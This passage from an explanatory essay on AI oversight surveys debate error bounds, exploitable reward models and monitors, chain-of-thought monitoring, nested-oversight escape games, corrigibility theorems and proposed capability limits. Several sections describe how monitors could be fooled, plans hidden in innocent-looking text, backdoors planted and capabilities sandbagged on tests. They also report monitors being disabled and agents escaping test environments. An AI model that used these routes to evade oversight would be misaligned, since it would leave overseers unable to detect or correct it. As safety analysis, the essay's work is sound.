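With $\rho = 4$, three levels and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, she loses at least 1.4% of runs, no matter where the mistakes are or how much she knows about them.

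Here $\varepsilon$ must be the error rate for this supplier, because Alice may have chosen the supplier for its misleading photographs. The company can measure this rate after she commits by having a more careful team recheck 3,000 of the photographs, drawn at random as Bob's were. If the team finds no mistakes, it can exclude an error rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This works only if the team can see what the original judge missed. The company must also prevent Alice from adding a caption to the photograph, since that would give her back the wide channel.

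### Several judges

If three directors vote separately and each form has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of misleading each of them, its probability of misleading a majority is at most about three in a million. For 1,024 forms, the bound on the probability that any of them misleads a majority is about 0.3 per cent, whereas the bound with one director is above 100 per cent. But shared errors weaken a panel of people, as they do a panel of AI models. If half of the forms that mislead one director mislead all three, the bound is about 51 per cent.

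Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result of any method they tried with human judges. No method significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges. When similar AI judges discussed a question before deciding, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a mistaken minority did, which is a reason to collect votes before any discussion.

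For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and the reviewers together found 93. Pooling reviews therefore helps a lot when nobody has chosen the errors to be hard to find, though Litvak didn't count false alarms, which pooling would also add up. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so an agent that knew these results would leave information out.

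### Discounting fragile arguments

The sensitivity limit in the supplier debate already rules out arguments that a few wrong answers could overturn. Irving proposes a rule that deals directly with the judge's mistakes. Before the debate, Bob marks a set of questions, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any such set.

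The rule can be far too strict if $\varepsilon$ is defined over too broad a range of questions. With 10,000 suppliers, one in a million photographs is about 9,700 photographs. Bob could concentrate them on a single supplier and overturn a true claim that rests on 66 good sub-claims out of 99 at each level, which takes only 4,913 changes. He couldn't overturn the verdict on a supplier with a perfect record, because that takes $50^3 = 125{,}000$ changes. Wei Dai raised a similar worry in a comment on Irving's post and asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$ for questions whose true answers nobody knows.

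Irving replied that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers to compare against. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stopped producing useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving said this second option was not "amazing". It sets $\varepsilon$ by how much caution still allows useful work, which may be much less than the judge's real error rate requires.

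## Which alignment proposals assume an agent of limited capability?

Irving's fallback option, choosing a level of caution that still allows useful work, resembles how developers already align AI systems. They use methods that seem to work on the agents they have, and few of these methods have a proof that covers every agent. The table compares the main proposals with the schemes that have proofs on three questions.

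| Method | What the agent may do without limit | What the method assumes it can't do | What happens if it can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment gate | Compute, plan and rewrite itself | Act except through the gate | It moves money another way |
| Consensus sampling | Compute, for the hostile models | Corrupt too many models or misreport probabilities | Unsafe text gets out |
| Interactive proof | Compute | Predict the checker's random numbers | False claims pass |
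| Debate with a program as attacker | Compute and choose where to lie | Predict the random draws or mislead the person at the end | False claims win |
| Learned reward model | Improve at whatever the reward model scores correctly | Find bad answers that score well | Training rewards bad answers |
| Trained monitor | Anything harmless | Find harmful actions that the monitor misses | Harm goes unnoticed |
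| Reading written reasoning | Plan in readable text | Plan harm silently or in code | The text looks innocent |
| Interpretability (reading a model's internal activity) | Compute in ways the tool can read | Hold aims in a form the tool misses | The tool finds nothing |
| Iterated amplification | Combine easy answers into hard ones | Imitate well in training and betray later | Later models inherit the fault |
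| Weak-to-strong training | Know more than its teacher | Learn the teacher's mistakes | It says what the teacher would wrongly approve |
| Nested oversight | Nothing, since each model may be only somewhat abler than its overseer | Outwit that overseer | A hostile model becomes the next overseer |
| Nayebi's five utilities | Plan perfectly | Have other goals | The theorem doesn't apply |

The schemes with proofs restrict the agent's channels or information, and Nayebi's theorem restricts its goals. Every other method in the table assumes the agent is bad at some task or does not attempt it.

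### Helpers that an agent can exploit

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those answers may be bad. Suppose one possible answer in a million is bad but gets a top score. A search that tries 100 answers at random has about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding one, while a search that tries ten million will almost certainly find one, even with the same reward model.

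*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, applied this worry to most alignment plans of the time. It called reward models, monitors and AI judges "helpers", and argued that a plan fails if the main system exploits them. The risk depends on whether the main system can do this and whether training gives it a reason to. In ratings it described as subjective, FAR.AI rated the risk high for learned reward models and debate, medium for iterated amplification, and low to medium for imitation and auditing tools.

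Researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The attacker's training used less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. So a helper can be excellent on average and still lose to an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

Some defences have proofs. The image classifier DensePure had a certified accuracy of 77.8 per cent on a standard test, meaning that it classified that share of images correctly and no change below a certain size could make it wrong. The guarantee holds against any attacker, but only for changes too small to see. When the permitted changes were three times as large, though still invisible, certified accuracy fell to 54.6 per cent. An agent writing to a monitor can change every word, so a guarantee of this kind would cover very little of what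 it could do.

FAR.AI estimated a 20 per cent chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transformed the world, and a 35 per cent chance that nobody ever would. Later measurements support its concern about helpers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, an AI critic learned to exploit an AI judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, weak language models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but not when the gap in capability was too large.

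Monitors have been tested more directly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and who disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort.

A formal guarantee for a monitor doesn't necessarily cover such an attack. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal techniques to obtain formal guarantees for deployed agents. In their standard form, these techniques use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set level on new cases of the same kind. An overseer who relies on the standard form assumes that the agent can't produce cases of a different kind.

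### Reading what the agent thinks

METR still concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their planning in text, while a person can plan an attack without writing anything down.

Chain-of-thought monitoring assumes that a model can't do the dangerous part of its planning without writing it down, and can't write it in a form that looks innocent. A typical language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so a long calculation has to pass through the text, where a monitor can read it. Both assumptions become less safe as models improve. A model that can plan ten steps ahead without writing needs to write down less of its plan than one that can plan two, and ordinary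 sentences can be worded in enough different ways to hide a code.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing "I could hide this from the director", it may stop considering the idea or only stop writing it down. A monitor that reads only the text can't distinguish the two. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists exposing written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" among the issues it covers.

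Interpretability tools read the network's internal activity instead. One advantage over reward models is that the agent gets no direct reward for fooling a tool that isn't used in training. But FAR.AI points out that developers can still indirectly select for agents that fool the tool if they use it to decide which training runs to abandon.

Suppose 99 of every 100 training runs produce a hostile model, and the tool catches 90 per cent of hostile models and never flags a safe one. If the developer repeats training until a model passes, the chance that this model is hostile is

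$$\frac{0.99\times 0.1}{0.99\times 0.1 + 0.01} \approx 91\% .$$

A developer who uses a detection tool to select models favours the hostile models that the tool misses, even if no model knows about the tool or tries to fool it. If an agent does try to fool it, the overseer also has to assume that the tool can detect every form in which the agent could hold a harmful aim. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser, Kim et al.) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficient inspection can't establish this for arbitrary networks.

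### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one, or from a person. Suppose a clerk labels 1,000 invoices as genuine or fraudulent and gets 50 wrong. A company trains a model on these labels, hoping it will learn to recognise fraud. A model that recognises fraud perfectly agrees with 950 of the labels, while one that learns to predict the clerk's labels agrees with all 1,000.

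The labels therefore reward the model for predicting the clerk's decisions, including the mistaken ones, rather than the truth. The method can still work if the clerk's mistakes are harder to learn than the truth, for example because they come from tiredness and follow no pattern. Models are sometimes more accurate than the labels they were trained on. But a more capable model can also learn subtler patterns in the mistakes, and an agent with no limit could learn every pattern and so know exactly which fraudulent invoices the clerk would approve.

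Iterated amplification tries to keep the teacher's abilities from falling behind the model's. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises it as a way to build a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. A person splits the question into parts and gives them to copies of a model. Developers train a new model to imitate the combined answers, and the new model then helps with harder questions.

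In the version that FAR.AI rated as medium risk, the model learns only by imitation and chooses which questions to ask copies of itself, so it has a reason to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. But one bad answer can spread through the rest. If each question splits into ten over three levels, there are 1,110 sub-questions. If each sub-question has a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting the result, the process fails about 10.5 per cent of the time.

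That calculation assumes that failures are accidental. A hostile agent could imitate perfectly throughout training and behave differently afterwards, and its training scores wouldn't reveal this. Both methods therefore assume either that training doesn't produce such an agent or that the agent can't recognise when training has ended.

### Measuring a chain of overseers

Nested oversight is a plan to oversee very capable systems in stages. A trusted model oversees and helps align a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often such a chain would succeed.

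They set up games between a Guard, which plays the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. In each game, the models played in both roles, and each received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}} .$$

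The Guard has a 50 per cent chance of winning when its rating equals the Houdini's, and a 9 per cent chance when the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They then fitted lines relating skill in each role to general ability.

The four games were:

- Mafia: one hidden player tries to survive discussions and votes among five villagers, who are the Guards.
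- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, the Guard, picks one.
- Backdoor Code: the Houdini adds a hidden fault to a working program. The program must still pass its normal tests but fail on an input that the Houdini chooses. The Guard inspects the code five times and takes a majority vote.
- Wargames: one model plays an AI trying to escape from its company and another plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

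| Game | What changed with general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, Houdinis barely changed | 9.4% |

The success rates are for the whole chain, using the number of steps that works best. The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

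The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The 14 models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points, not 400. The strongest was a version of ChatGPT from early 2025, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026.

The games are simplified too. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more working faults but didn't hide them any better, and many of the faults would be obvious to a person. In Wargames, the models only described an escape. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, but developers had not trained any of them to do so. The Houdinis' line may therefore be flat because these models made little use of their ability. If so, there is little reason to expect it to stay flat for more capable models.

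### How many steps should the chain have?

More steps make each contest easier but add another chance to fail. Suppose skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability, and a Guard has an advantage of $b$ points over a Houdini of the same ability. If the final agent is $g$ points above the first overseer and the chain has $n$ equal steps, the method of Engels and colleagues gives a success rate of

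$$p(n) = \left(1+10^{(g/n-b)/400}\right)^{-n} .$$

With $g = 800$ and $b = 400$, the results are:

| Steps | Chance of winning each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |

Four steps are best, slightly ahead of five. As the Guard's advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches $g\ln(10)/400$, where $g$ is the gap in points. This limit is about 4.6 for a gap of 800 points and 8.6 for 1,500. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, because splitting the gap only adds contests that the Guard will probably lose.

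The formula multiplies the chances of winning each step, which assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different steps may depend on each other. For example, if every model in the chain learns from similar data, a trick that works on one overseer may work on the next.

### Why a falling success rate is a bounded guarantee

Now keep the same advantage and let the gap grow. With the best number of steps, the chain succeeds 33 per cent of the time at 800 points, 11 per cent at 1,600 and 1.2 per cent at 3,200. Each doubling of the gap squares the success rate. At best, a chain like this supports a statement of the form

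$$\forall A :\quad \text{gap}(A)\le g \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\text{oversight fails}]\le \varepsilon(g) ,$$

where $\varepsilon(g)$ approaches 1 as $g$ grows. The quantifier covers only agents up to a certain rating, and the overseer has to know that the agent is one of them.

The success rate doesn't always fall to zero as the gap grows. In three of the four games, skill rose faster for Guards than for Houdinis. Suppose Guards gain two points for every one that Houdinis gain, starting from equal skill. With steps of 200 points, the chance of winning a step climbs from 24 to 50 to 76 per cent and soon passes 99, so the chain succeeds about 8 per cent of the time however large the gap is. But this holds only if both skills keep rising linearly. Engels and colleagues expect skill to level off eventually, and if it levels off for Guards first, this minimum no longer holds.

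Even the version with a limit on ratings is stronger than the evidence supports. The formula covers every agent with a given rating, including one that has practised only escaping, but the fitted lines describe how models with that rating played on average. In the Go result, for example, KataGo lost to an opponent with a seventh of its training, although an overseer relying on general measures of strength would have expected it to win.

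Engels and colleagues tested their method on a counting game in which players take turns to raise a total by 1 to 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who goes first and stops at 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, however capable the opponent is. This player's rating would depend on which opponents it had faced, but the proof that its strategy wins covers every opponent. The payment gate also plays perfectly already, so making it more capable would not improve its play.

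Some proposals model a capability gap between the judge and the AIs it oversees, but not the gap's effect on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) considers a judge less capable than two AI consultants and assumes that the judge has small error rates, where an error means rejecting an answer that both consultants give or, if they disagree, picking neither of their answers. Two consultants who agree on a false answer would therefore get it accepted almost every time.

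Repeated use lowers the chances further. If each test of a chain carries a chance $p$ of permanent loss of control, the number of tests until the total chance of loss reaches one half is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

With a 1 per cent chance of failure each month, the cumulative chance of failure passes 50 per cent after 69 months, or less than six years. With the 67 per cent failure rate in the four-step example, it passes 50 per cent in less than one month.

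### Corrigibility for an agent with the right goals

Nayebi's corrigibility theorem needs no limit on the agent's intelligence. The agent plays a game in which it can act at once and disable its off switch, propose the action and wait for a person's answer, or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

$$U = \alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5 .$$

The five terms reward, from highest weight to lowest, waiting for approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that the agent always does best by waiting.

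Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval, $U_1$ changes from 1 to −1, which lowers its score by 20 points. Disabling the switch can't improve its score for keeping the switch usable, so the most it could gain in return is 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, or 19 in all. A perfect planner therefore waits. A worse planner is more likely to make a mistake, so greater capability helps the overseer in this example.

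But the theorem covers only agents that maximise these utilities. It does not apply to an agent that secretly values money more than approval, so it specifies what to build but does not protect against a system that turned out differently. Nayebi recognises this problem in the case where an attacker overwrites the utilities, which the undecidability proof addresses.

Nayebi's theorems require the learned total utility to be close to the true total in every possible history, but the abstract describes the learning error as mean-squared, which is an average. A model could have a tiny average error and still give a high score to one rare lie, and a perfect planner would find that lie.

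The extension to many steps has a more serious restriction. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, the value the agent places on a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires three safety margins to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma} ,$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible total score. One of the margins is always less than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, because the weights above $\alpha_4$ are all larger. Both can hold only if

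$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma} \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma < \frac19 .$$

So the theorem applies only to an agent that values a reward on the next step at less than a ninth of the same reward now, and few useful agents discount future rewards that heavily. The bound on failure also contains a factor that exceeds $9^9$, about 390 million, after ten steps, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. The result for a single round doesn't have these problems.

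Nayebi proves that an agent can defer without being beneficial, and vice versa. The proof that these five utilities benefit people also assumes a vigilant person, who shuts the agent down whenever the available evidence makes that the better choice.

### Relying on what present models can't do

Developers already have to decide whether to use models for which they have no proof of safety. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act undetected.

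METR's October review agreed with the rating, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version.

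Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

AI control research aims to keep models safe even if they try to cause harm. Its safety evidence also depends on evaluations of what current models can do.

Such evidence can go out of date quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information to examine how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company can therefore pass a capability threshold without knowing it, and any argument that depends on staying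 below it then fails.

Anthropic says its argument could be wrong if its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, if those capabilities change suddenly as models grow, or if models recognise tests more often than it thinks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

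Testing for inability is especially difficult because an agent can fail on purpose. If the company asks its agent to break into a copy of the payment gate and the agent fails, either it can't do it or it is hiding that it can. To rule out deliberate failure, the company needs evidence that the agent can't recognise the test, or can't hide its ability during training, and that evidence comes from more tests of the same agent.

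## Should oversight aim for guarantees at any capability?

Developers have to collect new evidence for every model that it is too weak to cause harm, and a capable model may be able to make that evidence unreliable. Some researchers therefore want designs or proofs that hold at any capability. Others would limit capability to a level that people can oversee, and a few would not build much more capable systems at all.

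### Designs that stay safe as the agent improves

Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, sets the most demanding standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, last updated in 2016. He asks designers to imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. The design passes if the AI would stay aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely. If it would do harm, he asks why anyone would write a program restrained only by its ignorance and weakness when they could have written a different one.

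This isn't the same as a capability-independent guarantee. The payment gate's guarantee fixes the agent's channels and covers every strategy. The omnipotence test fixes the design $D$ and removes every limit on what the AI can know or do:

$$\forall c : \; D \text{ at capability } c \text{ causes no catastrophe}.$$

No gate can make an omnipotent agent safe, because the agent doesn't need to send requests through it. Only the agent's aims could make it safe. In Nayebi's single-round theorem, a perfect planner with the right five utilities waits for approval. This is closer to what Yudkowsky wants than any proof about a monitor.

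Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, proposes a weaker goal. His Arbital essay *Scalable AI control* aims to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. He saw no such gap at the time, but thought one could open if developers became especially good at building systems that pursue easily measured goals. He calls a method scalable if it works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful, which probably rules out any hand-written reward function.

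Both standards address the worry that a method can fail without warning. Suppose the company rewards its agent for every week without a supplier complaint. A weak agent can earn the reward only by making fewer mistakes, but a stronger one may discover that it can hide complaints before the director reads them. The score improves the whole time, so the company can't tell from its records when the method stopped working.

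The obvious objection is that nobody knows how to build a useful agent that meets this standard. Developers train their systems instead of writing the goals in, so they couldn't "write different code" even if they knew what the code should do. Engineers also routinely accept limits, and people use bridges that a heavy enough lorry would break. That comparison is only partly fair, because an agent, unlike a lorry, might look for weak points. But if no available method meets the standard, it is little help to a developer choosing among them. I think it works better as a question to ask about a design than as a condition for using it.

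### Proofs about the agent and its surroundings

Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable general AI. They pointed out that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible, and that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People could therefore let a powerful, untrusted AI write both a system and a proof that the system meets their requirements, and would need to trust only a small proof checker.

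Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues set out a broader programme in 2024, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

Critics focus on the words "relative to the world model". In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. He also argued that the most worrying threats are too complex to model accurately enough, and that a guarantee about a physical machine needs continuing inspection. For example, programmers could prove that the software in a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence on a banned list.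 But to prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need to predict what every possible sequence does in a human body.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proved limit on the chance of harm when the world model is right, and let $\delta$ be the chance that it is wrong in some way that matters. Then

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \le \varepsilon + \delta .$$

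If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1 per cent, the total is about 1 per cent, and a better proof won't reduce it. Nobody can prove a value for $\delta$, and a hostile agent would look for the places where the model is wrong.

One reply is to use several models of the world instead of relying on one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an AI that has no goals of its own, keeps many theories of the world with explicit uncertainty, and can serve as a guardrail for other agents. Suppose an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm under a theory weighted at 95 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance under another weighted at 5 per cent. The combined risk is about 2.1 per cent, and a cautious overseer would block the action. This helps when the uncertainty is about which theory is right, but the combined figure is unreliable if none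 of them is close to the truth.

Moon and Varshney's 2026 containment verification is a different kind of reply. It covers only what software lets through, so it needs no model of physics or biology. Such proofs have also become much easier to produce, as Claude's work on 123 software libraries showed. The programme therefore looks strong for software boundaries but weak for harm in general, roughly as Dickson's argument implies.

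### Limits that rise with safeguards

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Each guarantee would then have to cover only the next range of capability, not every possible agent, and developers could learn from one range before entering another.

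They think limits are needed even if alignment is good. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

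The plan depends on measuring capability reliably, but ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on the MMLU benchmark in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that developers' safety commitments give them.

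Pachocki's proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the text has $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, then

$$L = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L} .$$

$L$ is the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37 and 47 per cent for the correct next token. One could not tell from those percentages where mathematical discovery would begin. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores,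 as Mowshowitz (2026) records in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### What perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3, another reasoning model, has roughly the same loss and scores 149.

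An overseer who measured only loss would therefore have had to stop before GPT-4o to be sure of staying below 149 on that index. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same rate held under a cap, a year's progress would take about 23 months (range 16 to 34). Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to the leading labs, which would put all their effort into the remaining methods.

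Scores from different labs aren't comparable either, because each lab tests on its own code and may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a file, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.9 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would fix the tokenization problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily build a shared test (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

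They are more worried about cheating. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. As in tests for inability, a model can easily do badly on purpose, and here the developer has a reason to make it do so even if the model has no reason of its own.

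Under a cap, researchers could also keep finding better training methods without using them. A lab that broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the methods, could then catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would slow development and developers could add other limits later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, prefer to limit an input. Labs would use at most 15 per cent of their computing to make AI more capable, and auditors would verify how they use their computers. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an explosive speed-up of AI research by a year, which they think is probably not enough.

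Someone also has to enforce any limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first threshold, an inspector or a penalty. Anthropic has gone further on inspection, with a plan in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. They would check, among other things, how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee the company's agents.

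### The case for not building

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that nobody has shown that people could control a superintelligent system, and that anyone who wants to build one must show this first. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* describes four kinds of control, using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. With each kind, the car behaves more sensibly but the passenger decides less. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a service station. Under delegated control, it decides for itself where the passenger ought to go.

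He also argues briefly that full explicit control is impossible. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", obeying requires it to disobey, and disobeying means it has done what it was told. But this shows only that no machine can carry out every order a person can phrase, which is as true of simple machines as of a superintelligence. The payment gate avoids the paradox because it accepts only payees and amounts.

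The impossibility theorems have the same limitation as support for his conclusion. Undecidability affects even a twenty-line program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture, so it can't show that highly capable systems are a special case. An overseer can also avoid the problem by rejecting agents it can't verify or by blocking the bad event. FLP applies only to groups that must agree without clocks or randomness, and the impossibility result for three machines no longer holds when a fourth is added. None of these results implies that a useful, highly capable system must escape every protocol.

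The case for not building far more capable agents is stronger when it doesn't rely on the theorems. Agents have already broken out of test environments, and nobody has shown that a far more capable agent couldn't get past a gate built around it. A company might accept a 1 per cent chance of losing £10,000, but few people would knowingly accept the same chance of permanently losing control to AI. On this view, the lack of a safety proof is enough reason to wait, even if nobody has proved that these agents are dangerous.

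Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave the best-known reply in an earlier OpenAI essay. They argued that the benefits are so large, the costs are falling so fast and so many groups are working on the technology that stopping it would require something like global surveillance, which might still fail. This serious objection also applies to the limits that Altman and Brockman now propose, since a secret project can exceed a cap as easily as it can break a ban. Falling costs make both harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, after five years a fixed limit on computation will allow abilities that once required 32 times that limit.

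### How much warning would people get?

Much of the disagreement comes down to how far capability can rise between measurements. Suppose harm becomes possible at capability $C$, capability grows at rate $r$, testing and stopping take time $t$, and the measurement can be too low by $e$. Developers then have to stop when the measured capability reaches

$$C - rt - e .$$

If growth is steady and measurement is good, this margin is manageable. If AI starts to speed up its own development, $r$ may rise while developers are deciding whether to stop. A new training method can also raise $e$ without anyone noticing. People who expect either problem want guarantees that don't depend on the margin, or want to stop much earlier. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold already gives their view some support.

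### How much useful work is left?

An agent that may only write machine-checked proofs could still do a great deal in mathematics and software, but it would be much less useful for negotiating a merger. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* examines a compromise in which a confined AI only answers questions. Such an AI is safer than one that can act freely, but it could still manipulate people, or they could come to depend on it.

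Suppose an unrestricted agent earns the company £1 million a year and a tightly gated one earns £200,000. The unrestricted agent might also cause a £50 million loss, while the gated one can't. The gate is worth having if the yearly chance of that loss is above

$$\frac{£800{,}000}{£50{,}000{,}000} = 1.6\% .$$

Two directors who want the same things can therefore disagree because one thinks the chance is 1 per cent and the other 3. Experience won't settle the disagreement soon, since they would need more than 180 years without a loss to rule out a yearly chance of 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Competition also discourages companies from choosing the gate, because one that does loses £800,000 a year to a rival that doesn't, at least until the rival suffers such a loss. Altman and Brockman want shared rules for this reason.

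### Can a proof make matters worse?

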